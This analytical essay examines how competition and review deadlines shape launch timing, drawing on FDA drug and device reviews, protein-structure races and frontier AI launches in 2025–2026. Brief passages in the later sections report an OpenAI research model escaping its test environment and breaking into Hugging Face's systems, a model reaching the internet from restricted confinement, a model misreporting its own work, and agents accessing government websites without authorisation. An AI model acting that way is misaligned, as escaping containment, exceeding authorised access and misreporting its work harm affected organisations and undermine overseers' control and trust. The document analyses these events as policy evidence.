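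Deadlines could plausibly weaken a drug's label and warnings, because reviewers settle these near the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush labels and left too little time to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. They were less sure that, within the deadline years, drugs approved at the last minute went before a committee less often than others.

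If hurried reviewers do pass more bad products, they also give developers less reason to test before filing. According to Psychiatric Times, the 2008 study recommended that the FDA rely more on staff and less on deadlines, and suggested this would keep reviews just as efficient. The agency had already begun to relax its deadlines that spring.

### Waiting longer for being first

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of medical device spends 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the second. That implies a review of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for the second. According to an earlier version of the paper, the analysis uses FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007 and compares the first device in each category with the second. In that version, Stern also estimated that a delay of this length could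 cost a company about 8 percent of the device's expected lifetime revenue.

Stern found that approval times had much more to do with whether the FDA had published objective guidelines than with how novel the technology was, which mattered little. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the agency issued guidance on nine kinds of device, waits for later applicants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. Some of that improvement might have come without the guidance, since an agency probably writes it after learning how to review a product.

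A war of attrition should last longer in this situation, because the second applicant can use lessons learned at the first applicant's expense. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that a long wait hurts most when money is short. But this doesn't prove that any company held back a finished device until a rival had filed, since small companies may simply invent fewer new kinds of device.

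The data also cover only devices that won approval, so they leave out companies that gave up halfway. Stern acknowledged this limit in comments on a 2013 presentation for IGERT, a US graduate training programme. If pioneers give up more often than followers, the real penalty for going first is larger than 7.2 months.

Review doesn't have to penalize the first entrant, though. Stern cites earlier studies of drugs, which found that the first to enter had an advantage with the regulator. One possible reason is that a drug counts as a priority if patients have no satisfactory alternative, so the first treatment for a disease is more likely to get the shorter deadline. An authority that wanted AI developers to stop waiting for each other could give the first entrant a shorter deadline too, or publish its tests and standards before anyone files.

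### Racing without a regulator

Scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins compete to publish first, usually without knowing how far rival teams have got. This makes their field a good place to test models of preemption games in which progress is secret. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) analysed 20,434 of these shapes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

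Researchers can use the archive to measure quality without asking anyone's opinion. To determine a protein's shape, scientists grow crystals of it, scatter X-rays off them and fit a model to the results. Hill and Stein combined three standard measures into one index, and none of the three depends on how important the protein is. Resolution is the finest detail that the data can distinguish. R-free measures how badly the model fits data that the scientists set aside while building it. The third measure counts the parts of the protein chain that bend at implausible angles.

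The researchers judged which proteins were worth racing for by predicting how often other scientists would cite each result, using only what was known before the work began. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with proteins at the 10th. The higher-ranked proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the results were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is a large gap.

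Hill and Stein considered whether the quality gap arises because important proteins are harder to study. Large proteins are harder to crystallise and model, but allowing for size reduced the gap by only a tenth. The gap shrank somewhat but remained when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so it doesn't arise only because careless people choose fashionable topics.

Their best evidence comes from publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their results in journals and cared much less than other scientists about being first. The quality of their work fell much less on promising proteins, and they spent slightly longer on those proteins instead of hurrying. If promising proteins were simply harder to map, the groups' quality should have fallen just as much as other scientists' did. The difference between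 the two kinds of scientist suggests that competition alone cut more than four months from work on promising proteins and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. These estimates may be too low, because the public groups still cared somewhat about being first.

Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with similar proteins from other species. Human proteins attract more rivals because they matter more for medicine. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, scientists spent about two months less working on them, and the quality of the work was 0.2 standard deviations lower. Taken literally, these estimates imply that going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is not believable, and Hill and Stein warn that their data contain no such extreme case. The estimate may be so large because the recorded races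 capture only a small part of the competition that scientists feel, or because human proteins differ in some other way.

Hill and Stein also directly compared proteins that had been in a recorded race with those that hadn't, and found that the raced ones took less time but were no worse. They attribute this to the difference between an actual race and the fear of one, since a scientist may hurry because of a rival who never appears. That explanation fits the theory, in which a developer reacts to what it expects its rival to do, but the case then rests on their indirect comparisons.

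In one experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results and were randomly told that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a rival was very unlikely expected to take 17 months to finish, while those told one was very likely expected to take 11. The second group planned only slightly fewer of the usual checks, an overall drop of 3.4 percent. The drop was larger, at 5 to 10 percent, for repeating the main experiment or running additional ones. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several fields found similar results for time and, in most fields, for checks. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and people may act differently in a real race than they plan to in an imaginary one.

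Scientists hurry to publish first even though losing the race is not a disaster. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten by a rival were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. They were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal, according to iSchools, an association of university departments that study information. Qi's model also predicts a strong reaction to a modest prize.

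Exaggerated fears of being beaten can add to the rush. iSchools reports that 877 structural biologists overestimated both the chance that a rival would beat them and how much this would harm them. AI developers that made the same mistakes would launch earlier than they needed to. Better information about rivals could slow such a race, but a developer that learned its rival was close would speed up.

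Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by determining the structures of the same proteins again. But they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, which cost about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Slowing down the first team's work would have been cheaper. Until the better structures were available, other researchers had to use the original ones. About 35 percent of the first structures from ordinary laboratories lacked the resolution that drug designers need.

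### Long trials and late approvals

A long review can also change which products companies develop. A trial of a treatment for late-stage cancer finishes relatively quickly, because researchers soon learn whether patients live longer, while a trial for early-stage cancer or prevention can take many years. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found that private research was heavily concentrated in the quick trials, and publicly funded research less so.

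Companies have reason to avoid long trials because they may be impatient and because patents last for a fixed term, so each year of testing leaves one year less to sell the product without competition. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) uses an economic model of the same problem in devices to estimate that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise companies' efforts to develop products for the EU by about 13 percent. This figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

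The cancer study has a clear weakness: early and late cancers differ in more than the length of their trials. For example, scientists may have had better ideas for treating one than the other. Comparing public with private research helps because both face the same scientific obstacles, but governments may also choose their projects for other reasons. The result still suggests that developers may turn to products that need less evidence if a review demands evidence that takes years to collect. Models of a single launch date leave out this effect.

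Economists have argued for half a century about how much harm such delays do. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) examined a 1962 US law that required drug companies to prove that new drugs worked. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number was less than half the prediction, and Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from missing or late drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

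Critics pointed out that the decline began before 1962 and that other countries also saw fewer new drugs, so the law can't explain all of it. Simply counting new drugs also treats a near copy of an existing drug the same as a breakthrough. Peltzman's estimate has held up less well than his basic point, which is that people notice the victims of a bad drug that a regulator approved, but rarely those who would have benefited from a good one that arrived late.

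Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the US with the EU, where companies could sell medical devices after less testing. They found signs that doctors and patients learned something useful from the stricter American tests. In their model, the American rules came close to the best balance between information and delay, while the EU would have gained from more testing. Monitoring products after launch could have improved outcomes further. These conclusions depend on how well the model captures what buyers know and want.

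The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* summarises contrary research by Parker Rogers (2023), who found that lighter rules for some medical devices could go together with more innovation, lower prices and better safety. The threat of lawsuits may explain the surprising safety result, since a manufacturer that can't cite a regulator's approval in its defence has more reason to be careful. If so, the finding supports liability more than it supports having no rules, and it may not apply to products whose failures would bankrupt the company.

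### Which lessons apply to AI?

Patents are the biggest difference between drug development and AI development. A drug company usually patents its drug before the long trials begin, so it can test for years without much fear that a rival will copy the drug and take its market. The race comes earlier, when companies compete for the patent. An AI developer has no such protection while it tests, and a rival can launch a comparable model at any time. Drug companies' willingness to accept years of trials is therefore poor evidence that AI developers would accept months of testing.

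Delay also costs an AI developer far more than it costs a device maker. By Stern's early estimate, the 7.2 months that a pioneering device loses would cost its maker about 8 percent of lifetime revenue. At the 2 to 7 percent a week estimated from the OpenRouter data, the same delay would cost a frontier developer 47 to 90 percent. However, AI reviews would probably be much shorter. If a review took 30 days and the first model of a new kind had to wait 34 percent longer, the extra ten days would cost 3 to 10 percent, close to the figure for devices. The penalty for going first could therefore matter about as much in AI as in medicine.

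The effect of a review deadline depends on what happens when it passes. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a deadline pressures the agency to approve it. Under Executive Order 14409 or Senator Warner's bill, the developer can launch when the review period ends, even if the evaluators haven't finished. That doesn't pressure them to approve anything, but they may find a danger after the launch. The FDA's experience is more relevant to the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which would give the government the power to refuse approval. If Congress added a deadline to either, it could expect many decisions to come just before the deadline. Congress could reduce the pressure by not tying the reviewer's budget to speed.

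Reviewers of AI models would also have less evidence to judge by. A drug trial measures an outcome that the company and the regulator agreed on in advance, such as survival, but nobody has an equally good measure of whether a frontier model is safe. Stern's results suggest that written guidance would shorten reviews considerably and reduce the disadvantage of filing first. But guidance on AI tests may be out of date by the next generation of models, while guidance on a type of device can stay useful for years.

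Drug regulators have more time to learn about safety problems than regulators of frontier AI would. According to the trade publication AJMC, a study of drugs that had a safety problem within five years of approval found that the median time to the first official action fell from 3.1 years before a reform of drug monitoring to 1.8 years after it. A frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. If the authority acted as slowly as drug regulators, few people would still be using the model by then, and its successors might have inherited the same fault.

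An AI developer can often repair its product after launch. A team that rushed a protein structure has to grow new crystals, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it or tighten its monitoring for every customer at once. Shorter testing before launch is therefore easier to defend for faults that show up quickly and do limited damage, such as false answers. Repairs after launch don't help with published weights or with a hacking tool that criminals need to use only once.

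## What do frontier launches since 2025 show?

AI developers' launches test the timing models more directly than evidence from medicine or structural biology can. Developers seem to have rushed several launches in 2025 and delayed several in 2026. But they choose what to disclose, and most of these timing decisions had more than one possible cause.

### Shorter tests and faster launches

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023, but sometimes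 less than a week for newer models. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons.

All three articles repeat a single investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI's own account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* supports the claim that testing used to take months. The company describes giving more than 100 outside testers access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. It is harder to judge how much less cautious OpenAI had become by 2025, because automated tests can do some work in days that once took people months, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. The complaint about biological weapons is more worrying because it concerns what OpenAI tested, not just how long the testing took.

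No US or British law required these tests in April 2025, so a review deadline can't explain why they were cut. City AM links the cuts to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

Some developers also published their safety documents after launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model and its tests, about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. The companies may have finished testing before launch, but the first users had no way to check.

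In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks. Qi recounts that OpenAI moved resources from planned products to speed up its next release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. This is good evidence that a rival's launch changed OpenAI's plans, but it does not show that OpenAI tested less, because a company can also launch sooner by adding staff or dropping features.

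Qi also treats shorter gaps between launches as a sign of competition. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, but only four to go from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Yet testers reportedly had GPT-4 for six months. The testing could last longer than the gap because OpenAI was working on both models at once. The gap between launches therefore doesn't measure how carefully a company tests its models.

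### A clause about careless rivals

Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI does not launch a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

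If every developer had such a clause, one careless launch could lower standards across the industry. Each company would need to be only slightly safer than the least careful one. But the clause might also deter carelessness, because a company gains less from dropping a safeguard if its rivals will respond by relaxing theirs.

The clause may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising the framework in August 2026. The previous month, one of its research models had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

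### Four launches in 12 days

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. xAI followed with Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Qi describes these as four launches within six days, but the dates in Qi's paper span 12 days.

Suppose four developers each launch once in each 90-day period, on independent random dates. Once one has launched, each of the others has about a 12 in 90 chance of launching within the next 12 days. Any of the four could go first, so the chance that all four launch within 12 days is roughly 4 × (12/90)³, or 0.95 percent. The exact figure is 0.85 percent, because a first launch near the end of the period leaves the others fewer than 12 days. Such a cluster would happen by chance about once in 117 periods, or 29 years.

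This is weaker evidence that the launches were connected than it looks, because Qi chose these four launches after seeing that they were close together. Qi could have picked any month and any four developers, and could have counted minor updates as well as new models. By Qi's account, 12 developers had trained very large models by mid-2025. If seven developers each launched every 90 days, some group of four would by chance launch within 12 days about once every year or two. Four developers that each launched every 45 days would do so about once every two years. For a fair test, researchers would have to choose which developers and models to include before looking at the dates, then count the clusters over several years.

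Even if launches do cluster, this could have several causes. Launches by three or more companies can cluster in a preemption game, and a developer with a finished model may release it as soon as a rival moves. Several companies may also get new chips at about the same time, or all want to launch before business customers set their budgets for the next year. Internal schedules could help separate these causes by showing whether a developer changed its planned date in reaction to a rival or kept a date chosen to fit the business calendar.

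### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. It released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June.

Qi's paper includes a simple model of such staged launches, in which a developer that first releases to a tenth of the market earns a tenth of the revenue and causes a tenth of the harm, but still learns something about the risks. Qi predicts that the limited stage will be shorter when first-mover advantage is larger, because the developer gives up more by keeping most customers waiting. By that reasoning, Anthropic either had little fear of losing customers during those two months or expected to learn a lot. But it also wanted to give defenders a head start, a motive that Qi's model doesn't include, and it may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

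OpenAI made more of its decisions in public. The table includes dates from Gangwar and from 日本時事新聞's news report on OpenAI's safety measures, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced extra testing for Astra because of its possible hacking ability |
| 18 August | Disclosed that it had halted part of its newest model's training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold |
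| 3 September | Launched GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one reached the internet from a restricted environment |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Published the system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards) for GPT-6.2 |

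OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a launch without a regulator's order. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to release the model in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about its own work. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

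The decision probably harmed OpenAI less than it would have harmed a developer that had fallen behind. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, so OpenAI gave up a product improvement without losing its place in the market. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, roughly two to seven weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1. OpenAI had hurried in December 2025, when Google had just overtaken it, but could wait in September 2026. This is consistent with the idea that developers launch sooner when a rival is close, though the test findings also differed between the two cases.

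OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. Customers don't want a model that misreports its own work, so a company that cared only about sales might have dropped it too. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the announcement came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. By then OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

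Computing power was also short. In early September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using too much capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs. A developer that can't serve more customers loses less by delaying a model that would attract them.

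After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its requirements for training, testing and release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, acknowledges that the stricter requirements slow its releases. This is plausible, since a delay costs money. But a developer also benefits from looking careful while governments consider new rules, so a count of the days added to each launch would be stronger evidence.

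None of these cases clearly shows a war of attrition. OpenAI attributed the delay of GPT-6 Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 to its own test results, not to what it could learn from a rival's launch. Siddiqui reports that Altman told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. In such a pause, the companies would agree to wait together rather than try to let a rival go first.

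### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures lagged behind the models' abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

Whether Kaplan is right depends on how many rivals are close behind. In Qi's example with two developers, competition brings the first launch forward to 0.38. If one developer makes a binding promise not to launch before 2.40, the other no longer has to fear losing the lead, so it earns most by waiting until just before 2.40, when its model is much better. One developer's promise would therefore make the first launch much safer, and that developer would still earn 0.215 as the follower, the same as in the race.

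If two other developers remain in the race, each still has to worry that the other will launch first, so the first launch comes as early as before. Anthropic had several strong competitors in February 2026, which supports Kaplan's argument. But the argument also makes a promise to pause much weaker, because a company that will pause only when its rivals do is least restrained when competition is strongest.

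Qi shows that promises by both developers to delay launch can work if others can see a breach and punish it. Without punishment, each developer ignores its promise and launches as early as it would have anyway. If the punishment is strong enough, both can wait until time 2.40 and earn 0.358 each.

The appendix to Qi's paper understates how large the penalty for cheating must be. Qi measures the temptation to cheat by what a developer would earn by launching at time 0.38, but that is only 0.215, less than it would earn by keeping its promise. The developer would earn much more, about 0.501, by cheating just before time 2.40. The penalty must therefore be at least 0.143, or 40 percent of what the developer earns by keeping its promise. If others would notice only half of all breaches, the penalty must be twice as large.

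Rivals could impose this penalty themselves by refusing to cooperate on later models. A developer that cheated would gain 0.143 once, then lose 0.143 on each later generation, because it would earn 0.215 in a race instead of 0.358. It would keep its promise if it valued each generation at least half as much as the one before. Qi expects promises to be harder to keep when first-mover advantage is larger, but with this punishment, a larger advantage increases the gain from cheating and each later loss by the same amount. The greater problem for AI is that a company may believe the next model will decide the whole contest, so rivals will have no later chance to punish it.

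Qi calls Anthropic's decision direct confirmation of the theory, but it matches the theory only loosely. In Qi's game, a developer ignores a promise that nobody can enforce. Anthropic withdrew its promise publicly, which suggests that breaking it would have hurt the company, at least its reputation. California's SB 53, which holds large developers to their own published safety frameworks, had also taken effect in January. Its fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model for a week, but they still give companies a reason to promise less. There is no evidence that the law influenced Anthropic, and the reason Kaplan gave was competition.

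Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though it had withdrawn the promise two months earlier. Written commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to how long a developer will wait.

### Can outsiders see a broken promise?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer ran all the tests it promised. A company could keep to an agreed launch date and still cut its testing short.

Developers' policies also leave room for later changes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of these policies share, including promises to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before suitable protections are ready, rules on how often to test, and plans to revise the policy periodically. Because revisions are planned, a company can often change a commitment without breaking it. OpenAI keeps its legal obligations in a separate document from its broader policy,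 which it describes as including practices that go beyond current law. A regulator may find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the broader policy.

Outside assessors could make breaches of an agreement between developers easier to see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings can support such an agreement only if rivals learn about a breach in time to respond.

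OpenAI has also asked for shared rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) proposes requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before their models' abilities pass agreed limits. The company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and describes its own pause in training as costly. To help developers agree on how to measure progress, it decided to publish how its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text, had changed over time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to change incentives and help with monitoring. These requests are close to Qi's conditions that others must see and punish a breach. But the plan doesn't yet specify the first limit or how a developer would pass the check, so nobody could identify a breach.

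### Launches after Executive Order 14409

In late June 2026, a few weeks after Executive Order 14409, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The order doesn't mention approving individual customers, so the request supports the view that the government can influence a launch beyond what its written rules require. The request was about who could use the model and when, so it doesn't show that OpenAI tested for longer.

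Launch dates alone could hardly reveal the order's effect so soon. If four developers each launched every 90 days on average, there would be about eight gaps between launches in the order's first six months. If those gaps varied as much as gaps between random events, their average would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 64 days. Even if every launch were delayed by 30 days, the length of the order's longest review, the effect could be indistinguishable from chance.

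Even a clear increase in testing after June would not prove that the order caused it, because other events during those months could also have changed developers' behaviour. OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face incident in July, and California's reporting law was already in force.

### What data would answer the question?

A list of known launches and delays leaves out most of what researchers need. Newspapers are more likely to report a cancelled model than an extra week of testing, and companies may abandon models without announcing it. For every frontier model, including those that never reach customers, researchers would need to know when training ended, when each round of testing began and ended, and when the developer filed for review. They would also need the launch date the developer planned before learning of a rival's plans, and a record of the faults it found and fixed.

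Researchers would then need to compare similar models that faced different rules. The federal framework covers only models whose hacking ability passes a certain level, so they could compare models just above that level with models just below it. Developers might deliberately keep a model below the level, which would make the comparison unreliable but would also show that they wanted to avoid the review.

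Randomly assigning review lengths would give clearer results. The government could give some models a ten-day review and others a 30-day review, then compare how long developers tested before filing. Suppose testing times typically differ from the average by four weeks. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a four-week difference between the groups would take about 32 launches, or two years if four developers each launched four models a year. Detecting a two-week difference would take about 128 launches, or eight years. Comparing the number of serious faults found before and after filing might give a useful answer sooner.
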